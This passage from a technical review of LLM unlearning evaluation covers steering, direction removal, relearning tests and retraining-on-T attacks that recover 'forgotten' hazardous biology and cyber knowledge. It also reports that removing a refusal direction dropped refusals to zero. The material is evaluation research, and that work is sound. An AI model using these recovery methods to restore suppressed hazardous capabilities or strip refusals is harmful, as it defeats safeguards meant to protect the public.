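Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget set less accurately. Steering recovered a good part of the answers even with the methods in the last two rows, which, unlike training a model to say that it doesn't know, are quite different from refusal training.

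The scores are best cases because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the push and the layers by trying different settings on the forgotten questions themselves. They wanted to estimate the most that an attacker could extract. The scores therefore overestimate what one fixed setting would achieve, especially with only 40 questions about two authors. But this tuning can't explain all of the recovery. Choosing the best of 256 settings, for example, provides at most 8 bits of information about the answers, far too little to specify facts about two people's lives.

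Random vectors of matching size also produced small gains. Xiang and colleagues suggest that any large enough disturbance may weaken the effect of the unlearning. The gains were much smaller and less consistent than those from the real vectors, but they show why recovery scores should be compared with results from random vectors.

The activation measurements fit the steering result. For the same question, the original and unlearned models had very similar activations through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the difference grew sharply after that. This suggests that unlearning mainly changed the later processing, which turns information into words. The paper acknowledges that similar activations don't prove a model is still retrieving a fact, so the recovered answers are the stronger evidence.

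The experiment is more useful for testing what remains in a model than for showing how a likely attack would work, because computing the vector requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The facts it tests are also simple, and Xiang and colleagues caution that knowledge from a model's original training, which includes most hazardous knowledge, may respond differently.

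*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier steering method that recovered answers about Harry Potter well but failed on two TOFU authors and on single facts that experimenters had overwritten. Its vectors pointed towards the forgotten subject, while those of Xiang and colleagues reversed a shift that unlearning had caused. The two studies used different models, so comparing them doesn't show why the later method succeeded on TOFU and the earlier one didn't. But the later result is a good reason not to treat the earlier failure as evidence that unlearning erases facts about individual authors.

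### Controls for steering

Steering with random vectors measures how much recovery comes from disturbing the model at all. A matched vector, built by the same procedure from unrelated material, is a stricter comparison because it may share general features with the real vector that a random one lacks. Neither control measures how many answers the model could guess. That requires applying the same steering to a model never trained on the target facts. With TOFU, this could be a model that learned about the other authors but not the two targets, and then had the same training to say that it doesn't know. If steering makes this model produce plausible birthplaces and some are right, the model being tested has to score higher to provide evidence that its knowledge survived.

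The steered model's output must also make sense. Strong steering can damage a model enough to change its answers on a multiple-choice test for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and some of the new answers will happen to be correct and look like recovered knowledge. Experimenters can check for such damage by reading what the model writes and by testing it on ordinary subjects, where its score should stay about the same.

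An informal study posted on a forum in 2026 shows how much these checks can matter. The researcher tested six copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each put through a different unlearning method, on the biology questions from WMDP. The original model scored 73.2%. After the researcher removed a direction associated with the forgotten subject, four of the six unlearned models scored higher. Removing a direction needs the same controls as steering.

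| Unlearning method | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| A variant of RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| A method based on "I don't know" replies | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

Removing matched and random directions produced no significant recovery, and scores on the general MMLU test stayed flat. These two checks suggest that all four gains are real. But the NPO model, which had the largest gain in the table, wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, both before and after the intervention, so its gain is the hardest to interpret.

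The researcher also read a small sample of replies to questions on which the RMU models' answers had changed. The explanation supported the correct option in 40% of the replies for RMU and 47% for its variant. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or gave no support for it. Unlearning itself probably caused some of this confusion, since only 63% of the explanations supported the answer even on questions that the RMU model answered correctly both before and after the intervention. Still, the multiple-choice scores overstate how much usable biology came back.

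In the same study, one intervention failed to recover knowledge that another did recover. In the variant of RMU, one direction controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 98% to zero, but biology accuracy didn't rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing the direction associated with the forgotten subject raised the same model's accuracy by almost 24 points. Someone who had removed only the refusal direction could have concluded that the model had lost its biology knowledge.

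## Relearning speed as a test of surviving knowledge

Steering leaves the weights alone, and a single vector often can't undo what safety training did to them. Retraining changes the weights directly. If an unlearned model regains its old answers after much less training than it would need to learn them from nothing, something it learned before probably survived and helped. The same reasoning about human memory goes back to 1885, when the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that apparently forgotten material takes less time to relearn than it took to learn. Psychologists call the difference savings. For a model,

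savings = (steps for a naive learner − steps to relearn) / steps for a naive learner

A step is one update to the weights, and a naive learner is a comparable model that never saw the material. The unlearned model and the naive learner train on the same data until they reach the same score. Suppose the naive learner needs 400 steps to answer 70% of the test questions correctly and the unlearned model needs 60. The savings are (400 − 60)/400, or 85%. If the naive learner needed only 70 steps, the savings would be 14%, even though the unlearned model still needed 60.

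Ebbinghaus compared the speed of relearning with the speed of first learning. That comparison doesn't work well for a language model, because it was first trained on most facts about viruses while it was still learning grammar and basic science. When experimenters retrain it, it already has that background, so it would learn even new facts faster than it learned facts originally. Experimenters therefore need to compare it with a separate model that has the same background.

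### A forgotten language in speech models

Korean-born adoptees raised in Sweden and the Netherlands relearn to distinguish Korean sounds unusually quickly, although they no longer speak or understand the language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in speech recognition models. They trained each model on English, French or German, switched it abruptly to another of the three, and later retrained it on the first.

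In the paper's main example, a model learned some German and then switched to French. To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the model's current audio layers to the text-writing part of the earlier German model. Within 4,000 updates, this combination correctly predicted only 25.9% of the next pieces of German text, compared with 25.4% when the audio was shuffled, so the audio had practically stopped helping. Meanwhile, the model's French became about as good as that of a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

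The drop in German doesn't prove the model had lost all its knowledge of the language. The old text-writing part would also fail if the audio layers had kept the information but begun to encode it differently, much as an image classifier can stop recognizing a class when its last layer no longer fits its activations.

Plantinga and colleagues did find traces of the first language when they trained linear probes to identify individual speech sounds from the activations at each of the 12 audio layers. In the first eight layers, the probes identified German sounds more accurately in the German-then-French model than in a model trained only on French, and the advantage was largest in the first four. In those four layers, they also did better on a model that had switched from English to French than on the French-only model, presumably because English and German share many sounds. But across all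 six possible language switches, probes in the first eight layers were more accurate on models that had learned the tested language than on models that had started with a different one.

This trace helped the model relearn German. The German-then-French model reached 70% accuracy on German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the English-then-French model (10.9% to 14.8%). These figures imply that training on English first saved only about 2% of the steps, so nearly all of the benefit came from German itself.

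Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the German-then-French model and the French-only model, trained both briefly on French to let them adjust, and retrained them on German. Swapping the first four layers shrank the advantage more than swapping later ones. They write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the body they claim only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it.

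Early training in German therefore raised probe accuracy most in the layers that sped up relearning most. This is better evidence of a link than separate measurements of probe accuracy and relearning speed. It still doesn't show that relearning depended on the specific information the probes detected, because the exchange replaced everything in those layers.

The savings were also small. The model needed 86% as many steps as a naive one, and a model that had kept most of its German should need far fewer. It retained some knowledge of the sounds of German but had to relearn most of its ability to transcribe the language. A probe on an unlearned language model could likewise detect a real and useful trace of knowledge that saves someone very little work in restoring the capability.

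### Wrapped capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already used relearning to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models on artificial tasks such as counting how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then trained them to count *b* instead. In most settings, linear probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. When the fine-tuning had been gentle, deleting as few as 5 to 15 neurons improved the models' counting of *a*. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an old capability and leaves the capability mostly unchanged.

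They then trained the models to count *a* again. Models whose original training had included plenty of practice with *b* did well after 100 to 1,000 iterations, and models with almost no such practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500. By the formula above, the savings were between 78% and 98% for the first group and about 33% for the second. These figures are rough because the comparison model was trained to perfect accuracy, and some of the faster models may have met a looser standard.

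In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a naive learner that had not been trained on any stories with twists. Before the retraining, four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so their head start was already visible in their outputs. The other two started at 12%, the same as the naive learner, but learned faster. After 30 iterations they put twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, compared with 31% for the naive learner. After 300 iterations they had reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. By 3,000 iterations the difference was gone.

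Those two models support the idea that a hidden capability returns faster than a new one develops. But nearly every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories, and a difference of two or three stories could easily be due to chance.

### What a step count leaves open

Many relearning tests lack a control model that never learned the material. Lynch and colleagues retrained "Who's Harry Potter" on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, which brought its familiarity score close to that of the original LLaMA2 chat model. This shows that the unlearning was easy to reverse in practice, but not that the knowledge had survived, because nobody retrained a comparable model, not trained on the books, on the same sentences. Without that comparison, even very fast relearning can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

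The retraining sentences came from the novels themselves, so they could also have taught the model the answers. Comparing it with a model that never learned the material, retrained on the same sentences, helps address this problem, but testing on facts left out of the retraining data is more direct.

Related knowledge speeds up learning too. A model that knows ordinary virology will probably learn a new fact about a virus faster than one that doesn't, whether or not it was trained on that fact before. If the naive learner lacks that background, the comparison will overstate how much hazardous knowledge survived. The test can also understate it, because a model may relearn slowly when unlearning has damaged its general knowledge of biology, even though some hazardous facts are still in its weights.

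A method can also slow down training without removing anything. Consider an invented network with a single adjustable weight *w*. Its stored activation is +*s* when the answer is A and −*s* when the answer is B, and its output is *w* times that activation. The correct outputs are +1 and −1. Unlearning has set *w* to zero, and gradient descent on half the squared error now has to bring it back. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error by

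1 − 0.1 × *s*²

| Size of the stored activation *s* | Error remaining after each step | Steps to remove 90% of the error | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 22 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2,302 | 100% |

In both cases, a probe can identify the answer perfectly from the sign of the activation. Shrinking the activation tenfold removes no information but makes relearning about a hundred times slower. Larger training steps would make up for most of the delay, so anyone who tests only one step size can mistake slow relearning for missing knowledge.

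### Matching outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, designed an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another from scratch on English alone. They call the English-only model an oracle because it behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs hardly differed, and trained a third, randomly initialized model to copy the oracle in the same way.

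All three models now gave nearly the same outputs, so testing their answers would not have shown any difference in their knowledge of Korean. When Lee and colleagues retrained them on Korean, the model that had once known the language relearned it much faster than the oracle, while the model that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same pattern appeared in models that had learned arithmetic and then copied an oracle that had never seen multiplication or division. Lee and colleagues tried several training settings and compared each model's fastest recovery, so a poor choice of settings probably doesn't explain the difference.

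Since the outputs matched and the lessons were the same, the advantage must have come from the weights. Ordinary unlearning left a similar advantage. Lee and colleagues used gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, then trained fresh models to copy each unlearned one. The fresh models relearned the target material more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without it.

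The experiment shows that a model's outputs can look exactly right while its weights still hold something useful. It is weaker evidence about how hard particular facts are to remove, because Korean and multiplication are broad skills that take a long time to learn for a model that never had them. A few facts about a virus might take so little training to learn that even a large percentage reduction would make no practical difference.

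### Why relearning is fast

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies two-layer networks that learn logical clauses, each a combination of inputs that the network has to detect. With only two layers, experimenters can see which weights encode which clause, so they can inspect the weights that remain after a clause is erased. They compared three ways of erasing a clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on it. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to copy the old one on the other clauses only.

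The table shows how far each method moved the weights that encoded the erased clause, where 0 means they still pointed in their original direction and 1 means their new direction was unrelated to the original. It also gives the median number of passes through the retraining data before the network again detected the clause 80% of the time.

| Erasure method | Change in the weights | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
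|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37, but 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

Gradient ascent and the task vector hardly changed the direction of the weights, so the network had little to relearn. The last column is the best evidence that the clause survived, because the network couldn't have learned from the other clauses which inputs belonged to the missing one.

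The distilled network never trained on the erased clause, so it can serve as an approximate naive learner. When the networks trained only on that clause, gradient ascent's savings were (17 − 7)/17, or 59%. When they trained on all the clauses, the distilled network still hadn't recovered when the experiment stopped after 60 passes, so gradient ascent's savings were at least 85%. The amount of surviving knowledge was the same in both tests, so a savings figure also depends on what else is in the retraining data.

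The experimenters also examined the direction in which the weights moved during recovery. For each clause, let *d*₀ be the difference in weights between the erased network and the original, and *d*ᶠ the difference between the retrained network and the erased one. They measured

parallel fraction = length of the part of *d*ᶠ that lies along *d*₀ / length of *d*ᶠ

If retraining moved the weights at random, this fraction would average about 0.4 for a clause with four inputs. In the task-vector networks, it was between 0.91 and 1.00, whether or not the retraining data were related to the erased clause. The experimenters conclude that recovery mainly reverses the erasure rather than drifting randomly back to a working network.

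That conclusion is plausible, but the measure may overstate how cleanly retraining reverses the erasure. All the inputs in a clause play the same role, so almost any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together. Erasure and retraining could therefore change the weights along the same line even if retraining had no particular tendency to undo the erasure. The fraction also has no sign, so it would be just as high if retraining moved the weights further in the direction of the erasure. The return of the clause itself suggests that they moved back.

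A different explanation applies to answers written in a fixed form. Some experimenters had concluded that retraining revives forgotten answers mainly when the retraining data share a topic with them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that the larger retraining sets in those tests had also received more training. Most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared when every set got the same number of training steps and the best result for each was compared. For the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless filler text restored about as much overlap with the original answers as text about the novels. Some of that overlap may be common phrasing, so it doesn't measure exactly how many facts were recovered.

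A test on TOFU used a stricter measure, counting an answer as correct only if it contained an invented author's exact full name. The experimenters trained a LLaMA2-7B chat model to forget ten of these authors, then compared two sets of questions for retraining it. One set asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and the other asked for the full names of different authors, in sentences of almost the same form as the test questions. Whether the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, retraining on the names of different authors brought back more of the forgotten names.

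This result is stronger than it first appears because the same-form questions contained none of the missing names. The on-topic questions could have retaught the answer, since they often contained the missing name and some paired it with the birthplace that the test question used as a clue. After studying only other people's names, a model is very unlikely to produce an unusual full name exactly unless that name was still in its weights.

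To explain the effect, the experimenters separated each answer into its standard wording ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. For each part they calculated the model's loss, which rises as the model finds the correct words less likely, and compared

loss ratio = average loss on the standard wording / average loss on the name

The ratio rose during unlearning. Because the questions and answers all had the same form, the training had suppressed the common wording more than the names. Retraining on similar sentences about other people restored the wording, and the names came back with it. When the experimenters rewrote the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1, and after enough unlearning the names no longer returned during the retraining they tried.

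Fast relearning can therefore happen because retraining restores a way of answering, while the facts were intact all along. A method can also appear thorough when tested with one retraining set and fail with another. The effect is probably strongest in TOFU, where the answers follow a few templates. Hazardous biology appears in many kinds of text, so suppressing one form of sentence would be less likely to hide it.

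### Models that never learned the biology

For hazardous biology, a naive learner has to be a large model trained from scratch without the relevant documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several such models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from the WMDP biology papers, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They also trained a model on unfiltered text.

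The test itself also contains clues to the answers. Choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model could appear to relearn biology just by learning to do this. The researchers therefore left out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and also tested whether their models preferred the correct answer when each option was presented separately.

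O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with copies of the unfiltered one trained with circuit breaking. Like RMU, this method acts on activations. It trains the model to produce activations for hazardous text that are at right angles to the original ones, to erase any linear trace of the original information. When they retrained the models on biology papers, the filtered ones resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which they estimate is more than ten times as much retraining as earlier post-training safeguards withstood.

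They then retrained the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly began to answer the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Both kinds of model were trained on the same articles, so if the articles had taught the answers, the filtered models should have improved too. The circuit-broken models must therefore still have had the knowledge in their weights. If circuit breaking had achieved its aim, a linear probe on their activations would have found nothing, and an auditor who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

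The difference in speed on the biology papers is harder to interpret because a filter that removes documents containing words such as "pathogen" also removes a good deal of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on general tests, but the filtered models may still have lacked background knowledge that helps in learning from specialist papers. Some of their resistance could come from this gap rather than from the missing hazardous facts.

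Another of their experiments showed that training can slow relearning without reducing a model's existing knowledge. They mixed documents with deliberately false biology into the last stage of training, expecting this to strengthen the filter. The models learned correct biology slightly more slowly during later retraining. But their scores before retraining often rose, possibly because even false documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

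How the developers filter the data also changes the baseline. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared an RMU model with three kinds of filtered model, all with 1.8 billion parameters, and measured how much text each needed to match an unfiltered model on the target subject. The savings in the table are calculated from these results, using tokens instead of steps.

| How the naive learner avoided the subject | Text needed, relative to the RMU model | Savings for the RMU model |
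|---|---|---|
| Developers removed whole documents | 1.5 times as much | 33% |
| Target words stayed in the text, but the model didn't learn to predict them | 3 times as much | 67% |
| Developers removed the individual target words | 13 times as much | 92% |

The RMU model is the same in every row, yet its savings range from modest to almost complete. This may be because removing whole documents leaves scattered mentions of the subject in other documents, so the model trained on the filtered data may not have been fully naive. The gap between RMU and filtering also widened as the models grew. An experimenter who compares an unlearned model with a baseline that was exposed to some of the subject, or with a smaller baseline, could therefore conclude that much less knowledge survived than did.

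## Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that depends much less on comparison with a naive learner than measuring relearning speed does. They randomly split the facts a developer wants to remove into two sets, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both sets, and the experimenter then retrains the model on T and tests it on V. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T (RTT). If the facts are independent, meaning that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, retraining can't teach the model the answers in V. Any answers that come back must therefore have been in the weights already.

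For example, T might include the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Nobody could infer the second date from the first. But if unlearning had only made the model avoid giving dates for historical events, retraining on the first fact could undo that habit and bring back the second date too. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that RTT works because unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten facts, so removing it for some of them removes it for the rest.

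### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking whether the weights would be different if the fact were different. The founding year of the World Health Organization is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it is 1949, and suppose that developers there train a model in the same way on that world's texts. Both models then go through the same unlearning. If the method removes the founding year, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. The two sets of weights may still differ, because training involves random choices, but the differences reveal nothing about the year. In symbols, the condition is

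*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer to the question, *θ* is the model's weights after its original training, *U* is the unlearning method and *I* is mutual information. If both years are equally likely, *I* is 1 bit when the weights settle the question and 0 when they give no clue.

Activations can have high mutual information with labels even in a network with random weights. This definition avoids that problem because the answer itself differs between the two worlds. Random weights don't depend on either world, so the network's mutual information with the answer is zero.

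The definition only works for facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and a model can retain this general knowledge without retaining the founding year.

Nobody can train a large model once for every possible answer, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a substitute. High accuracy on facts that can't be guessed means that the weights must contain information about them. A standard result called Fano's inequality, which their paper doesn't use, shows how much. If a question has four equally likely answers and the retrained model is right with probability *p*, above 25%, then

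information ≥ 2 − *H*(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂ 3

where *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the model is right. The minimum is 0 bits at 25% accuracy, 0.40 bits at 60% and 0.96 bits at 80%, out of a possible 2.

Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because another way of attacking the model might do better. Deeb and Roger describe the developer's goal as finding

min over *U* of max over attacks of average accuracy on V

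The developer chooses the unlearning method, and an attacker who has the weights and the facts in T then chooses the best attack. RTT is one possible attack, so its score is a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve.

### The experiments on Llama 3

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on four sets of facts:

- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
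- MMLU contains exam questions. The experimenters sorted its subjects into ten categories with little in common, and kept each category whole when they divided the questions.
- WMDP-Deduped contains questions on biology and cybersecurity from WMDP, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. Llama 3 couldn't know these, so the experimenters taught them by fine-tuning before they applied unlearning.

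Each experiment used 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Unlearning used plain sentences stating the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by suppressing one format. Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers to each question. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Each score is an average over two choices of V, with an uncertainty of at most ±5.5 percentage points.

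They summarise the results with

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

On the three datasets that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining (its original training), the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. In one series of tests on the Years dataset, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after RTT, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%. RTT also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, even though linear probes on RMU models had done little better than guessing.

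Random Birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods.

### What a recovery rate of 35% means

A model can guess some answers correctly, and the recovery rate doesn't subtract these. To measure the effect of guessing on the birthday questions, Deeb and Roger took a copy of Llama 3 that had never seen any of the birthdays, retrained it on T and tested it on V. Their highest accuracy was 31.2%, or 49 right answers out of 157, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Part of the difference may be luck, since they took the best result from several training settings.

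Dividing 31.2% by the original model's accuracy converts it to a recovery rate. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, used the same four datasets and report that Llama 3 answered 99.3% of the birthday questions correctly before unlearning. A model that never knew the birthdays would therefore get a recovery rate of 31.2/99.3, or 31%. A rate below 35% means an accuracy below 34.8%, less than four points above the never-trained model and within the margin of error. Retraining recovered almost none of the birthdays, although the recovery rate could suggest that a third of them survived.

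The same correction applies to the other datasets. The last column in the table is

share recovered = (recovery rate − floor rate) / (1 − floor rate)

where the floor rate is the recovery rate of a model that never knew the facts. The original accuracies come from Guo and colleagues, and the floor for the three pretrained datasets assumes 25% accuracy from guessing.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Floor rate | Reported recovery rate | Share recovered above the floor |
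|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays, two of three methods | 99.3% | 31% | Below 35% | Below about 5% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 65.6% | 38% | At least 88% | At least 81% |
| Years | 63.2% | 40% | At least 88% | At least 80% |
| MMLU | 54.7% | 46% | At least 88% | At least 78% |

These figures are rough because Guo and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 3 and measured its accuracy before any retraining. The 25% floor is also probably too low for WMDP. If choosing the longest option scored 46% here, as it did on the full set of biology questions, the share recovered would fall to about 60%. Under any of these assumptions, retraining still recovered most of the knowledge from pretraining, and the contrast with the birthdays is larger than in the original rates.

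### Birthdays known to be hidden

Retraining (RTT) might have failed on the birthdays because it is too weak to find them. Deeb and Roger checked this by building a model that they knew still contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then applied gradient difference to the second half only. This left the first half unchanged, so the unlearning could block the birthdays from reaching the output but couldn't delete them from the layers that had learned them.

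They also made the birthdays harder to recover by using the birthdays of other invented people as the retain set, so the model had to suppress the dates for some people while still giving them for others. If it had learned to suppress everyone's birthday, retraining on a few people would more obviously have helped recover the rest.

After unlearning, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the retained ones. RTT raised its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as on the retained ones. That is about 78% of the way from the never-trained model's score to the original 98%.

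This makes the low recovery in the main experiment more convincing. RTT recovered birthdays that gradient difference had hidden in one half of a network, but almost none when the experimenters had not restricted teaching and unlearning to separate halves. The most likely explanation is that gradient difference removed most of the birthdays in the main experiment. But the artificial model is only one example of hidden knowledge, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to more natural cases.

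The birthday result also changed after the paper first appeared. The original dataset gave a few names more than one birthday, and RTT recovered the information with that version. A reviewer's question led the researchers to find the mistake. Once every name was unique, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and the wrong-answer method. The results on the other three datasets stayed the same.

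### Later tests

Guo and colleagues repeated the birthday test while developing an unlearning method, KUnBR. KUnBR looks for the groups of layers that seem to contain most of the target knowledge, places them in a copy of the original model and applies unlearning to them there, so that changes to other layers can't hide the knowledge before it is unlearned. They measure recovery as accuracy after RTT minus accuracy after unlearning. The last column in the table, which is not from their paper, rescales the final accuracy so that the never-trained model's 31.2% is 0% and the original model's 99.3% is 100%.

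| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after RTT | Difference in points | Position between floor and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% | 63.7 | 82% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% | 52.2 | 84% |
| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% | 15.3 | 72% |
| Wrong answers | 61.7% | 73.8% | 12.1 | 63% |
| NPO | 71.3% | 78.3% | 7.0 | 69% |
| KUnBR | 36.9% | 43.9% | 7.0 | 19% |

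NPO and KUnBR have the same difference in points, although the NPO model gets far more birthdays right in the end. NPO had removed so little that there was hardly anything to recover. Interpreting a difference therefore also requires the final accuracy.

The table also conflicts with the earlier finding that gradient difference and the wrong-answer method removed the birthdays. Those two methods left accuracy above 60% here before RTT, so Guo and colleagues may have applied them too weakly. Weak application can't explain the result for gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without a retain set. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 23.5%, and RTT raised it to 87.2%. The two teams may have used different training settings, or Guo and colleagues may have used the version of the dataset with duplicate names. For now, the claim that unlearning removes fine-tuned birthdays rests mainly on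 one set of experiments.

The results for knowledge from pretraining agree much better. On WMDP-Deduped, gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU all left Llama 3 with about 30% accuracy, and RTT brought it back to between 62% and 67%, compared with 65.6% originally. On MMLU, accuracy after NPO and then RTT was only 38.8%. This may mean that NPO broke the model rather than removed the knowledge more thoroughly, since the same model scored zero on separate tests of reasoning and general factual knowledge.

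In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RTT on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 57.6% of their cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, and RTT raised it to 54.6%. With a combination of newer techniques, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after RTT. Dividing accuracy after RTT by the original accuracy gives 95% for RMU and 55% for the newer combination. Subtracting a 25% floor from both accuracies first gives 91% and 20%, so the uncorrected ratio understates the improvement.

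Whether the newer combination removes the knowledge is less clear. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that retraining reverses these changes easily. Part of their approach is to push the changes into directions with little variation. They estimate the share of a change that retraining reverses as

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* *σ*² *n*)

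where *σ*² is the variance of the activations along a direction, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* *σ*² *n* is 3 for a direction with high variance. Retraining then reverses about 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses about 3%, and reaching 95% takes a hundred times as many steps.

All the information can remain in the weights even when reversal is slow, as in the invented network with a single adjustable weight. Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining examples pull in conflicting ways along these directions, so even unlimited retraining wouldn't reliably reverse the changes. That would make the method a stronger defence against retraining, but it wouldn't show that the weights no longer depend on the answers.

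### Why fine-tuned knowledge may be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so unlearning can easily reverse it. To remove the fine-tuned birthdays, unlearning only had to move the weights back towards those of a model that didn't know them. There is no such earlier model to return to for knowledge of biology, so unlearning may suppress those answers more easily than it deletes them.

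Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, put this argument into a theorem. Let *γ* be how far the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall, and let the cost be how far its score on other knowledge falls as a result. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost can be zero, because the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, under their assumptions,

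cost ≥ *μγ*²/(2*K*²) − *ε*₀*γ*/*K*

where *μ*, *K* and *ε*₀ are positive constants. This lower limit is above zero only if *γ* is greater than 2*Kε*₀/*μ*. If *μ* and *K* are both 1 and *ε*₀ is 0.1, for example, lowering the target score by 0.5 costs at least 0.075, while the theorem sets no minimum cost for lowering it by 0.1. The first part of the theorem says only that a free solution exists for fine-tuned knowledge. A developer who has already discarded the old weights still needs a method that finds it.

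They also compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge directly in two models that answer questions about images. One pair of test sets contained real and invented faces, and the other contained real and invented landmarks. The models had learned the real ones in pretraining and the invented ones in fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the invented faces and landmarks collapsed during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly, so the fine-tuned knowledge disappeared from the output sooner. They did not use RTT here, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of either kind stayed in the weights.

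Unlike the real faces, the invented faces and the birthdays are artificial and were learned late. A commenter under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post by Roger about the RTT paper, asked which difference matters, and Roger thought it was probably a bit of both. Another commenter suggested that random birthdays are easy to remove because a model has to memorize each one in isolation. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events also seem quite isolated. If isolation were the explanation, he would expect RTT to recover less from Years than from WMDP, and less from WMDP than from MMLU, but it worked about equally well on all three. A better test would scatter invented facts through a model's pretraining data and then try to remove them.

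The question matters for much of the evidence about unlearning because, as *PULSE* (2025) points out, TOFU and MUSE only test the removal of knowledge taught by fine-tuning. A method that passes those tests may still fail to remove biology knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuned knowledge isn't always easy to remove, though. RTT recovered the birthdays after RMU, and steering recovered facts about TOFU's invented authors.

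### Limits of the test

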